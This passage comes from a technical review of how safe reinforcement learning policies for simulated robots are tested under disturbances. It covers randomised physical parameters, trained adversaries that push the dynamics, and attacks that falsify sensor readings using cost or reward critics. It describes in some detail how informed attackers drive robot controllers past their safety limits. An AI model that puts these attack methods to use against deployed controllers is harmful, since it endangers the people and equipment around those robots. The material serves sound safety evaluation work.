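| Learned worst-case shifts | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
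| Adversary takes 10% of actions | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |

The policies with standard training met the budget 97% of the time during training in the unperturbed simulator, but in only 51% of the test cases. When Queeney and colleagues used a Lagrangian algorithm instead, the policies met the budget less often in training (85%) but more often in the tests (62%). Most of the improvement came from the four-legged robot's walking task. A better safety record in the unperturbed simulator therefore did not predict a better one in changed environments.

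The percentages depend on the chosen ranges. Shortening a walker's torso to one third of its normal length is a large change, and a narrower range would probably have produced fewer failures. Each percentage is also based on only 25 policies per method, five for each of five tasks, regardless of the number of test environments. The test cases are not independent, because a policy that fails with a pole of length 1.20 will probably fail at 1.25 too.

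### Shifts added to recorded movements

The methods in the table that shift the next state work on recorded experience. The robot trains in a single unperturbed simulator. After it has moved from state $s$ to $s'$, the algorithm computes where it might have ended up under slightly different dynamics:

$$\tilde s'=s+(s'-s)(1+\delta).$$

Queeney and Benosman draw five random values of $\delta$, separately for each coordinate of the state, with an average size of 10%. They then combine the five resulting estimates of future cost, giving the highest about 46% of the weight and the lowest about 6%. The policies met the budget in 80% of cases with these weights, compared with 74% when each estimate had a weight of 20%. Queeney and colleagues replace the random draws with two small neural networks. One learns the shifts that raise future cost most, and the other learns those that lower future reward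 most. These shifts averaged only 2% but produced a better safety record than random shifts five times as large.

These percentages are not comparable with the distortion in Bossens and Nitanda's Cartpole task. If a cart moves from 2.00 to 2.02 metres, shifting it by 1% of its movement puts it at 2.0202 metres, whereas multiplying its position by 1.01 puts it at 2.0402 metres. The second shift is about 100 times as large as the first, although both are 1% perturbations.

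Shifting recorded movements also does not require knowing which property of the robot will change. But it does not guarantee safety in the tests, because a torso of a different length may change the robot's movements by more than the shifts used in training, so Queeney and colleagues did not expect their policies to be safe in every test environment.

### Randomising the right parameter and the wrong one

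*Domain randomisation* trains a policy in many versions of the simulator, with parameters drawn at random from a chosen range, and maximises its average performance across them. Queeney and Benosman trained one group of policies on the middle half of each test range, so the pole's length varied between 0.875 and 1.125. For another group, they varied a parameter that stayed fixed in the tests, either the pole's mass or the friction between the robot's feet and the ground.

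Randomising the tested parameter during training raised the share of cases within budget from 51% to 76%. Randomising a different parameter raised it only to 55%, and the average cost was slightly higher than with standard training. In the pole task, randomising a different parameter increased the number of test cases over budget. One possible reason is that a pendulum's natural frequency depends on its length but hardly on its mass, so training with heavier and lighter poles does little to prepare a policy for longer ones.

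The 76% also overstates domain randomisation's performance, because its training range covered half of each test range. In the walker's and the four-legged robot's running tasks, its policies did not reliably stay within budget at parameter values outside the training range. The method earned the highest reward of all, but it aims for a good average over its training environments, and that average can stay within budget even when the hardest environments exceed it.

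An engineer who knows that only the payload will vary can randomise it in training and expect some benefit. If the engineer doesn't know this, testing only the randomised parameter will make the policy look safer than it is. A fairer test also varies properties that stayed fixed in training, such as friction for a robot that trained with random payloads.

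## Disturbances chosen by a trained adversary

A trained adversary is a second policy in the same simulator. It observes the state and chooses a disturbance in response, such as a shove just as the robot leans. Unlike a corner test, it can change the disturbance at every step of an episode. Its disturbances act directly on the dynamics, so unlike action noise, they can have effects that the robot's own motors could not produce.

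### How the adversary learns

Let $w_t$ be the disturbance at step $t$, $\mu$ the adversary's rule for choosing it and $\varepsilon$ its maximum size. The simulator computes the next state from the choices of both sides:

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,w_t),\qquad a_t=\pi(s_t),\qquad w_t=\mu(s_t),\qquad |w_t|\le\varepsilon.$$

If the tester freezes the policy $\pi$, the adversary can treat it as part of the environment, like gravity. It then faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which harm is its reward. Training repeats five steps:

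1. The adversary reads the state. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it also sees the action the controller has just chosen.
2. It picks a disturbance no larger than $\varepsilon$.
3. The simulator computes the next state, and the training program records the harm.
4. A second network, the critic, learns from these records to predict how much harm will follow a given disturbance in a given state.
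5. The adversary shifts towards disturbances for which the critic predicts more harm.

The critic is needed because a push may cause damage many steps later, for instance by starting a sway that eventually topples a pole.

The tester also has to define harm, which is total cost in a constraint-aware attack and lost reward in a reward attack. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) uses total cost divided by the sum of the squared disturbances. Doubling every disturbance quadruples the denominator, so the adversary benefits from small, well-timed disturbances.

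Many methods train the policy and the adversary together so that the policy learns to resist disturbances. This is harder than testing a frozen policy. *Taming the Adversary* warns that the adversary can learn faster than the policy, which makes the disturbances too aggressive and training unstable. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can recover from a strong disturbance on open ground, but may be unable to cross a narrow bridge under the same disturbance, even with unlimited training.

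Their solution is to weaken the attack wherever it would do too much damage. Suppose the best achievable return from a state is 100 without disturbance and 20 under the worst attack. With their parameter $\alpha$ set to 0.3, the attack must keep a return of at least $20+0.3\times80=44$ achievable. This helps a policy learn, but a safety test should not weaken the gusts on the bridge if real gusts are just as strong there.

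### The states from which safety is still possible

The *robust invariant set* contains only the states from which some policy can stay within the safety limits forever, whatever disturbances of the allowed size occur. It excludes, for example, the state of a car that is still on the road but already going too fast for the next bend. The controller was fixed in the cart example, but here it can choose its response.

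*Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) computes this set for an object that slides along a line. Its position and velocity must both stay between −2 and 2. The controller can accelerate it by up to 1 in either direction, and the adversary by up to 0.5.

Suppose the object is at position $x$ and moving right at speed $v$. Full braking stops it within a distance of $v^2/2$. If the adversary pushes right the whole time, the braking is only half as strong and the distance doubles to $v^2$. The object can stop in time if

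$$x+\tfrac12v^2\le2\quad\text{without disturbance},\qquad x+v^2\le2\quad\text{under the worst disturbance}.$$

At a speed of 1, the controller must start braking by position 1.5 without an adversary and by position 1 with one. When the matching condition for leftward motion is included, the invariant set covers five sixths of the permitted states without disturbances and two thirds with them. Li and colleagues' neural networks learned boundaries that closely matched the exact ones.

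Random pushes of the same size would hardly reveal the difference. Each simulator step lasts 0.005 time units, so an object that brakes from a speed of 1 receives about 200 pushes before it stops. If a coin toss sets the direction of each push, the stopping point varies with a standard deviation of only 0.02, while the adversary moves it by 0.5. If a policy starts braking at position 1.4, the object would stop near 1.9 in the random test, five standard deviations inside the limit, but at 2.4 under the adversary, which is past the limit.

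The size limit also determines whether the test is fair. If the adversary could push as hard as the controller, it could cancel the brakes completely, and only an object at rest would be safe. Any policy would then fail whenever the object started out moving, so failure would not be evidence of a bad policy.

For more complicated systems, the method learns the set from a *safety value*, which scores a state by the worst moment that follows it. Let $h(s)$ be the margin to the safety limit, with negative values outside it. If a pole may tilt by at most 0.2 radians, $h(s)=0.2-|\theta|$, where $\theta$ is the tilt. An episode in which the tilt peaks at 0.15 scores 0.05, and one in which it peaks at 0.25 scores −0.05, however brief the peak. The best achievable score satisfies

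$$V_h(s)=\min\Big\{h(s),\;\max_a\min_w V_h(s')\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The robust invariant set consists of the states with $V_h(s)\ge0$.

This standard is stricter than a cost budget because a single step outside the limit is a violation, and overshoot is not averaged.

### DRAC and its three test conditions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a second paper by the same lead authors, adds an adversary that attacks the task reward. Its method, DRAC (dually robust actor-critic), has a *safety adversary* that lowers the safety value and a *performance adversary* that lowers the reward. At each training step, one of the two is picked at random to act.

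DRAC trains its policy to maximise the reward under the performance adversary plus a multiplier times the safety value under the safety adversary. The multiplier varies by state and rises to a fixed maximum outside the learned invariant set, so the policy is trained there mostly to limit the violation, with little weight on reward.

| Environment | Safety limit | Policy's controls | Adversary's disturbance |
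|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Pole tilt at most 0.2 | Force on the cart, −1 to 1 | Force on the cart, −0.5 to 0.5 |
| RacingCar | Car stays between two boundaries | Two inputs, each −1 to 1 | Two inputs, each −0.25 to 0.25 |
| Walker2D | Torso tilt at most 0.25 and height 1.0 to 1.8 | Six joint torques | Six force components on the torso and feet, no limit stated |

In this version of CartPole, the policy has to move the cart to a target position quickly while keeping the pole nearly upright. The racing car has to follow the edge of a marked region, and the two-legged walker has to travel as far as possible with little effort.

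Li and colleagues compared six algorithms, all based on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning method. They tested each policy without disturbances, then against DRAC's safety adversary and then its performance adversary.

| Algorithm | Safety method | Adversary in training | No disturbance | Safety adversary | Performance adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Rew | Bonus for staying safe | None | Heavy violations | Heavy violations | Heavy violations |
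| RSAC-Rew | Bonus for staying safe | Performance | Heavy violations | Heavy violations | Heavy violations |
| SAC-Lag | Lagrangian penalty | None | Safe | Violations | Violations |
| RAC | Safety value | None | Safe | Violations | Violations |
| SAC-RIS | Safety value | Safety | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| DRAC | Safety value | Both | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The paper shows violations in curves and describes them in words but gives no table of their sizes, so the entries above can only be qualitative. Each curve averages five training runs. Even if all five runs of an algorithm were safe, up to 45% of its training runs could be unsafe, at 95% confidence.

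SAC-Lag and RAC were both safe until an adversary disturbed them, so a noise-free test is not enough. SAC-RIS stayed safe against the performance adversary although it had never trained with one. The theory predicts this, because the robust invariant set allows for every disturbance within the limit, whatever its purpose. DRAC's advantage over SAC-RIS was its considerably higher reward.

Training against a reward attack did not have the same effect. RSAC-Rew trained with an adversary and received a bonus for staying safe, but it violated the limits heavily even without disturbances.

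### An adversary fitted to one policy

Both test adversaries came from DRAC's training, so they learned from states that DRAC's policy visited. If DRAC's car usually keeps to the left of the track and a rival's car keeps to the right, the adversary has had little training in the places where the rival drives. The adversary's disturbances there may be weak or even help the rival.

The failures of SAC-Lag and RAC still count, because both policies broke the safety limits under permitted disturbances. An adversary trained against them would have found violations at least as bad, if its search was good enough. DRAC's perfect record is less conclusive, because its policy had trained against the same two adversaries. It may have learned to resist the disturbances they tend to choose and still be vulnerable to one that neither found.

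A fairer test freezes each policy and trains a new adversary against it. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested driving policies this way, with an adversary that disturbed acceleration and steering. The baseline policy had no collisions and a high reward at first, but its performance dropped rapidly as the adversary improved, so a tester who stopped early would have passed it. One of the policies trained in a nonzero-sum game, where the adversary's gain need not equal the policy's loss, kept a failure rate of zero.

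Even a new adversary can learn a poor attack, so it helps to train several. *MAGICS* (2024) tested controllers against disturbances from separate training runs and reported results against both the strongest and the weakest. It also tested a physical walking robot while a person tugged at it. The MAGICS controller and the baseline had both trained in simulation with tugs of up to 50 newtons. The MAGICS controller withstood varying tugs from different angles, while the baseline failed even under smaller ones.

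Another problem is that SAC-Lag and RAC, the DRAC baselines that were safe without disturbance, had never trained with an adversary, so their failures may reflect a lack of adversarial training more than a poor algorithm. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by retraining every baseline with an adversary. This compares the algorithms better, but it is slow, with training runs of up to four days, and it is unnecessary for someone who only wants to know whether one finished policy is safe.

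DRAC's tests also lack random disturbances of the same size, so they don't show how much of the harm came from the adversary's choices. *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020) made this comparison with two robot arms, though it measured task success, not safety. One arm had to pick up a block while an adversary controlled the other. The trained adversary lowered a normally trained policy's success rate by a further 30% compared with random movements. When the adversary couldn't reach the block first and push it off the table, it stretched out its arm to obstruct the other one.

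### RHC-UCRL in CartPole and Pendulum

DRAC requires safety at every step. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, instead limit the total cost over an episode while training against an adversary. They describe their work as the first, to their knowledge, on safety constraints under explicit adversarial dynamics, although DRAC came earlier.

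RHC-UCRL learns a model of the dynamics with several neural networks. Where the networks disagree, more than one prediction is plausible. The policy uses favourable predictions to plan actions that raise the penalised return. The adversary then uses unfavourable predictions to search for the response that lowers the same return most. The penalty factor is 30 in CartPole and 50 in Pendulum.

In CartPole, the adversary changes the cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity before the simulator computes the next state. The policy earns reward for keeping the pole balanced. The cost of a step is the cart's distance from the centre, and the budget is 30. To stay within budget over a full episode of 500 steps, the cart can average at most 0.06 metres from the centre.

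In Pendulum, the policy applies a torque to keep a pendulum upright, and the adversary changes the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. The policy receives a one-point penalty for each step in which the pendulum's height is below 0.7.

| Task | RHC-UCRL | RH-UCRL, the unconstrained baseline |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole reward | Near 500 after about 4,000 episodes | Slightly lower throughout |
| CartPole cost | Below 30 | Above 30 from about episode 1,000 onwards |
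| Pendulum reward | Stable from about episode 1,000 | Higher |
| Pendulum cost | Within budget | Over budget throughout |

These curves show that the constraint matters, but they don't show that training with an adversary makes a constrained policy safer, because the only baseline also trains with an adversary and ignores cost. That baseline might have exceeded the cost budget even without a disturbance. A constrained policy trained without an adversary would have been a more informative baseline, and DRAC's tests include two such policies.

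The experiment has no random-noise condition. Ganguly and colleagues also neither vary the size of the disturbance nor state its maximum, so the experiment does not show how large a disturbance must be to make the policy unsafe. The curves show results during training, while the policy and its adversary are both still changing. A low cost late in training may mean that the policy has become robust, that the adversary is stuck on a poor attack, or both. Training a new adversary against the frozen final policy would help distinguish these explanations.

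The paper also proves a bound on the total overshoot over all training episodes, with negative overshoot counted as zero. Under certain smoothness and learnability conditions, the average overshoot per episode approaches zero as training continues. But the bound contains a factor $C^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $C$ is greater than 1. With $C=1.1$ and 500 steps, this factor is about $5\times10^{20}$, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a CartPole run of practical length. The bound also measures overshoot under the adversary that the algorithm chose in each episode, which may not be the one that causes the highest cost.

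### Why the worst disturbance for reward may not be the worst for cost

In the CartPole task, the disturbance that lowers reward more can differ from the one that raises cost more. Suppose one disturbance topples the pole after 50 steps, with the cart an average of 0.1 metres from the centre. The policy earns 50 points of reward and incurs a cost of 5. Another disturbance leaves the pole standing but holds the cart 0.2 metres from the centre for all 500 steps. The policy earns 500 points, but its cost is 100, more than three times the budget. A reward attack would choose the first disturbance, and the policy would pass the safety test because the episode ended early.

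A disturbance that lowers the reward more can add less cost, even when reward and cost both seem to favour the same behaviour. In Pendulum, both favour an upright position. A height of 0.7 corresponds to a tilt of about 46 degrees. In the standard version of the task, the reward is reduced mainly by the square of the angle. Holding the pendulum at 44 degrees for 100 steps therefore lowers the reward by about 59 points but adds no cost. Knocking it to 90 degrees for 10 steps lowers the reward by only 25 points but adds 10 to the cost.

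The mismatch is smaller in DRAC's CartPole, where the safety constraint is on the pole's tilt and a fallen pole also means failing the task. This may be why the performance adversary also revealed safety failures in SAC-Lag and RAC there. A reward attack can therefore reveal a safety failure, but a policy that withstands one may still be unsafe.

The same mismatch arises when a policy is trained against an uncertainty set, so *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) defines a separate worst case for the reward and for each constraint.

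Combining reward and cost into one score does not reliably solve the problem, because the disturbance that is worst for the combined score can differ from both the worst for reward and the worst for cost. Suppose a policy's undisturbed cost is 7 below budget and an adversary can choose among three disturbances. The plain score below adds the lost reward to 10 times the added cost. The other two scores add the lost reward to a multiple of any cost above the budget, as the penalised return does.

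| Disturbance | Reward lost | Cost added | Overshoot | Plain score, factor 10 | Penalised, factor 10 | Penalised, factor 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | −7 | 100 | **100** | 100 |
| B | 0 | 10 | **3** | 100 | 30 | **150** |
| C | 60 | 6 | −1 | **120** | 60 | 60 |

Only B breaks the constraint. An adversary that maximises the plain score chooses C, and one that uses the penalised score with a factor of 10 chooses A, so the policy passes in both cases. With a factor of 50, the adversary chooses B. Ganguly and colleagues also set a high penalty factor, but the factor needed depends on how much the other disturbances can reduce the reward, which the tester doesn't know in advance.

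A safety test can avoid the problem by leaving reward out of the adversary's objective. If the policy has several constraints, each needs its own adversary, since the disturbance that tips a walker over may differ from the one that makes its joints move too fast. A separate attack on reward is still useful to check whether the policy can do its job under disturbance. The tester should record both reward and cost in every run, so that a policy that stays safe by doing nothing is not mistaken for a good one.

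## Attacks on sensor readings by attackers that know the constraint

An attack on sensor readings changes the policy's observations but not the dynamics, so a policy can pass such a test and still fail on a slippery floor. These tests are still useful because they compare attackers that have different amounts of information about the constraint, at the same noise scale and on the same frozen policies. The differences in cost show how much that information strengthens the attack. DRAC's two adversaries allowed a similar comparison for disturbances of the dynamics, but without a random baseline.

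### Five ways to choose a false reading

Liu and colleagues used PPO-Lagrangian to train a simulated car, drone and four-legged "ant" on two tasks. In the Run task, a robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurs cost for crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle task, it earns reward for following a large circle and incurs cost for leaving a safe zone narrower than that circle. The cost limit in training was 5.

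At each step, the attacker replaces the true reading $s$ with a false one, $\tilde s$, that differs by at most $\varepsilon$ in each component. Some of the attackers use two critics. $Q_r(s,a)$ predicts the future reward after action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q_c(s,a)$ predicts the future cost.

| Attacker | Choice of false reading | Knowledge of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Uniformly at random within the limit | None |
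| Maximum action difference | The one that changes the policy's action probabilities most | None |
| Adaptive | The same, but only in the riskiest tenth of states | Where cost is likely |
| Maximum cost | The one that leads to the highest $Q_c$ | Predicted cost of each action |
| Maximum reward | The one that leads to the highest $Q_r$ | None directly |

The maximum-cost attacker, for example, solves

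$$\max_{\tilde s:\,\|\tilde s-s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big].$$

The policy $\pi$ chooses an action based on the false reading, but the critic evaluates that action in the true state, because that is the state the robot is in.

The table shows the average cost per episode for policies trained without noise. The scale $\varepsilon$ was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots.

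| Task | Undisturbed | Random | Maximum action difference | Adaptive | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.16 | 16.7 | 0.04 | 3.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 20.5 | 48.3 | 1.8 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 42.0 | 29.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
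| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 67.4 | 80.6 |

Random noise pushed the average cost over the limit in four of the six tasks. Noise chosen to change the policy's actions as much as possible did so in only three, and in Car-Run the cost was slightly lower than without noise. The adaptive attacker used information about when the robot was at risk, but it still did less harm than random noise in three tasks. However, it altered only about 10% of the readings.

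Knowing which actions lead to cost made a much larger difference. The maximum-cost attacker pushed cost above the limit in all six tasks. It caused 11 times as much cost as random noise in Car-Run and 29 times as much in Ant-Run, but only 1.3 times as much in Car-Circle.

In Car-Run, the car probably exceeded the speed limit only slightly, even though it incurred 184 points of cost in 200 steps. Its reward, which mostly measures progress along the track, rose by only 11%. The undisturbed policy seems to drive just below the limit, so a slight increase in speed makes almost every step a violation. The cost counts violations regardless of severity, so a high total doesn't necessarily mean the car lost control.

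Liu and colleagues also plotted cost against $\varepsilon$. The cost generally rose with the noise scale for every attacker except maximum action difference, and it was already well above the undisturbed level at small scales.

The maximum-cost attacker does not find the true maximum. In three tasks, the maximum-reward attacker caused clearly more harm at the same scale. One reason is that the critic's predictions are for the undisturbed policy, so the attacker picks each false reading as if all later readings will be true. The critic's predictions can also be wrong. In Drone-Circle, the maximum-reward attacker cut the reward from 707 to 122, although it was meant to increase it.

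### Why raising the reward can break the constraint

An attacker that raises the reward can be as dangerous as one that raises the cost, because both tasks are tempting in the sense defined earlier, meaning that any policy that earns more reward than the best safe policy exceeds the cost limit. In the Circle task, for instance, a robot earns more by following the full circle, which takes it out of the safe zone.

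Such an attack is also hard to notice, because an operator who monitors only task performance would see the Car-Run car making better progress than usual.

Strictly, the argument applies only to an optimal policy. A cautious policy can earn more reward and stay safe because it has room to speed up. For one Car-Run policy trained against the maximum-cost attacker, reward rose from 506 to 553 under that attack, with an average cost of 0.0.

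Lowering the reward, by contrast, can leave a robot safe, as when a vacuum stalls in the hall. Liu and colleagues tested a minimum-reward attacker on four of the tasks. In Ant-Circle, the attacker reduced the plain policy's reward by more than half, and the cost fell from 4.5 to 1.2. In the other three tasks, the cost was almost zero.

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong, 2026) also attacks safety directly, but its attackers learn from the reverse of a written safety rule instead of from a cost critic. The rule scores an episode by its lowest safety margin, much like DRAC's safety value. The paper reports that these attackers cause more safety violations than existing attacks on reward.

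### Training against noise and against attackers

Training the Car-Run policy with random noise prepared it for almost nothing except random noise. The table compares this policy with policies that Liu and colleagues trained in other ways, all at $\varepsilon=0.05$.

| Training | Undisturbed reward | Cost, random | Cost, maximum cost | Cost, maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 561 | 16.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
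| Random noise | 557 | 1.0 | 183.8 | 183.9 |
| Smoothing, maximum action difference | 534 | 0.0 | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| Smoothing, maximum cost | 552 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Acting under maximum-cost attack | 506 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.02 |
| Acting under maximum-reward attack | 498 | 0.0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

A tester who used only random noise would pass the second policy, because its average cost was 1, below the limit of 5. Under either informed attack at the same scale, it did as badly as the policy trained without noise.

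Two of these training methods use the maximum-cost attacker. *Smoothing* lets the policy act on true readings but penalises it for responding differently to the attacker's false ones, which reduced the cost to 3.3. The other method made the policy act on the false readings throughout training, and its cost fell to zero.

That protection reduced the undisturbed reward by about 10% in Car-Run, but by 40% in Car-Circle and 56% in Drone-Circle. It was also incomplete, since the Drone-Run policy trained under the maximum-cost attack had a cost of 3.0 under that attack but 13.5 under the maximum-reward attack.

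Testing with one informed attacker isn't enough, because the maximum-cost attack missed a weakness in a second Drone-Run policy. This policy, trained with random noise, had a cost of 0.04 under that attack but 33.3 under the maximum-reward attack.

The theory behind smoothing is sound but gives no usable guarantee. Let $L$ measure how quickly the policy's action probabilities change as the reading changes. Liu and colleagues prove that a single false reading can raise the expected future cost by at most

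$$2L\varepsilon\,C_m\Big(p_s+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

where $C_m$ is the highest cost of one step, $p_s$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state on the next step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A smoother policy has a smaller $L$ and thus a lower bound. With $L=1$, $C_m=1$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and the paper's $\gamma$ of 0.995, one false reading can add about 20 points. Their bound for a whole episode then comes to more than 160,000, although the discounted cost can never exceed 200.

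### When random noise is not mild

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, found that random noise alone could do great harm. They tested four policies released by Liu and colleagues, each for a different task, at a scale of 0.10 in 300-step episodes. Their attacker estimates the constraint, which it doesn't know, from 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour.

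To measure what this estimate adds, the attack was also run with the data behind the estimate scrambled, so that the attacker aimed at a meaningless target. In this comparison, both versions had direct access to the policy and ran for 20 episodes per case.

| Disturbance | Car-Circle | Car-Run | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Uniform random noise | 39.1 | 34.0 | 11.7 | 128.8 |
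| Attack, scrambled constraint | 52.8 | 49.8 | 14.9 | 83.9 |
| Attack, estimated constraint | 100.7 | 70.2 | 68.8 | 267.1 |

Giving the attacker even a rough idea of the constraint added between 20 and 183 points of cost. But random noise also pushed the cost of all four policies well above the training limit of 5, and in Drone-Run it did more harm than the attack with the scrambled constraint.

A policy that stays close to its limit would explain this. Suppose a drone with a speed limit of 1.5 averages 1.45, and noise makes its speed vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. It then exceeds the limit on 31% of steps and collects 93 points in 300 steps. If it averaged 1.2, it would collect only about 0.4 points under the same noise. Even if random errors cancel on average, each one that pushes the speed over the limit causes a violation.

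Results for slower policies support this explanation. Car-Run policies trained with another algorithm, FOCOPS, earned 7% to 15% less reward because they drove more slowly, and they had no violations under Fan and colleagues' attack at scales of 0.05 and 0.10. But in Liu and colleagues' tests at 0.05, the maximum-cost attack raised the cost of FOCOPS policies to 27, which was over the limit, though far below the 184 of the PPO-Lagrangian policies.

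Random noise did no visible harm in tests on a physical robot. Fan and colleagues ran a small car on an indoor track and disturbed its processed camera image and its speed and turning readings at a scale of 0.1. The attack drove the car off the track in 17 of 19 runs, while random noise did so in none of five. Five runs are few, but the car also stayed on the track in nine runs with random noise at a scale of 0.2. The car's policy takes 130 numbers as input, so random errors may largely cancel out, as in the worked example's high-dimensional systems.

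The harm also grows unevenly with the noise scale. The next table shows the cost under the attack without access to the policy.

| Task | $\varepsilon=0.05$ | $\varepsilon=0.10$ | $\varepsilon=0.20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Circle | 80.6 | 96.8 | 124.8 |
| Car-Run | 1.9 | 58.5 | 256.6 |
| Drone-Run | 8.7 | 65.6 | 256.1 |

A tester who stopped at a scale of 0.05 would have passed the Car-Run policy. At that scale, random noise did more harm than this attack, and the maximum-cost attack had raised the average cost of such policies to 184. The figure of 1.9 is therefore low because the attacker was poorly informed.

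The attacker's knowledge can reverse the ranking of two defences. In Car-Circle, under Fan and colleagues' attack at a scale of 0.10, the policy trained by smoothing against maximum-cost readings had a cost of 0.8, while the policy that acted under the maximum-cost attack during training had a cost of 65.1. Under Liu and colleagues' maximum-cost attack at a scale of 0.05, the smoothed policies had an average cost of 91.1, and the policies trained under attack averaged 1.4. Fan and colleagues tested only one policy of each kind, and at twice the scale used in training, so the reversal may partly reflect those differences.

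### Attacks that end the episode early

A more damaging attack can produce a lower total cost, because a drone that crashes after 50 of 300 steps can't collect violations during the other 250. Fan and colleagues observed this in Drone-Circle. As the scale rose from 0.01 to 0.20, violations per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. The total cost rose to 54.8 at a scale of 0.05 but had fallen to 43.2 at 0.10.

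At 0.264 violations per step, a full 300-step episode would have a total cost of 79. If the average episode lasted only 100 steps, the total would be 26, about the same as the 27.2 measured at the smallest scale. The two conditions would then look equally safe if only total cost were reported.

Fan and colleagues therefore also report the violation rate over all episodes,

$$\frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sum_i T_i},$$

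where $C_i$ is the cost of episode $i$ and $T_i$ is the number of steps it lasted. This rate isn't enough by itself, because long episodes dominate it. Suppose one robot violates the constraint on all ten steps before it crashes, and another drives 300 steps without a violation. The combined rate is only 3.2%, although half the episodes ended in a crash. The share of episodes that end early has to appear beside it.

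The problem is worse when crashing adds no cost. In a fifth simulated task, on a road in the simulator MetaDrive, only speeding counts towards the cost, while collisions and leaving the road end the episode. A car that crashed before it could speed would have a perfect safety score. For the physical robot, Fan and colleagues avoided this by counting all the steps that remained after it left the track as violations. A car that left the track after 93 of 300 steps, with no violations until then, would have a violation rate of 69%.

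Episodes ending early may also explain the odd Drone-Circle results from Liu and colleagues. The maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks caused less total cost than the maximum action difference attack, but they cut the reward much further, to 153 and 122. The drones may have crashed sooner under these two attacks. This can't be confirmed from the published averages, which don't include episode lengths.

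### Errors that build up over time

A faulty sensor often drifts gradually instead of jumping at every step. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, test policies against an attacker that links each error to the one before. It too alters the readings and leaves the dynamics unchanged. If $p_t$ is the error at step $t$, the attack must satisfy

$$\|p_t-p_{t-1}\|\le\bar\varepsilon_t,\qquad \bar\varepsilon_t=\bar\varepsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\|p_{t-1}\|,$$

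where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The allowed change grows throughout the episode. Because no error may exceed $\varepsilon$, two successive errors can never differ by more than $2\varepsilon$, so the link stops restricting the attacker once $\bar\varepsilon_t$ reaches that value. With $\alpha=0.1$ and errors of full size, this takes at most 20 steps.

The table gives the average cost of policies trained without noise.

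| Task | Undisturbed | Random | Maximum cost | Linked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 7.8 | 7.2 | 76.4 | 75.4 |
| Ball-Run | 4.6 | 5.2 | 10.6 | 241.5 |
| Car-Circle | 0.2 | 0.2 | 25.6 | 2.7 |
| Car-Run | 0.0 | 54.5 | 282.0 | 30.8 |

In Car-Run, the linked attack did less harm than random noise, probably because it tries to lower the reward as well as raise the cost, and gives more weight to the reward. The linked attack therefore differs from the maximum-cost attack in both its goal and the link between its errors, so comparing the two attacks does not isolate the effect of either difference.

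Linking errors can make random noise more harmful, as the fixed slope did for the delivery cart, but it only removes options for an attacker. A perfect maximum-cost attacker could produce any sequence of linked errors of the same size, so the Ball-Run result shows that the actual maximum-cost attack fell far short of the worst case there.

Xu and colleagues also trained policies to resist the linked attack. This training reduced the policies' cost under that attack to between 0.2 and 3.8. Their costs were higher in all four tasks under the ordinary maximum-cost attack, including 15.6 in Ball-Circle. The linked attack was meant to lower reward, but it raised these policies' reward in every task, by 18% in Car-Run. It may therefore have been a poor attack on them, so their low costs under it are weak evidence of robustness.

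## How the tests differ and how to read their results

The experiments described so far disturbed different parts of the loop between the policy and its environment, and they measured the noise in different units. Many also left out a condition needed for a fair comparison.

| Study | Noise in the test enters through | Scale | Random noise and attack share a size limit | Source of the attack | Policy frozen |
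|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Actions | One replaced action after every ten | Yes | Agent trained to lower reward | Yes |
| Zubia and colleagues | Mass and friction | Multiple of the normal value | No attack in the tests | None | Yes |
| Daneshmand and colleagues | Actions | Standard deviation | No attack | None | No |
| Bossens | Transitions | Success rate; number of altered states | Not exactly | Arrows set by the designer | Yes |
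| Bossens and Nitanda | Physical parameters | Distance to the edge of a range | No random arm | None; all corners tested | Yes |
| Queeney and Benosman | Physical parameters | Value of the parameter | No attack in the tests | None | Yes |
| DRAC, by Li and colleagues | Forces and controls | Maximum size | No random arm | DRAC's own training | Apparently, at each evaluation |
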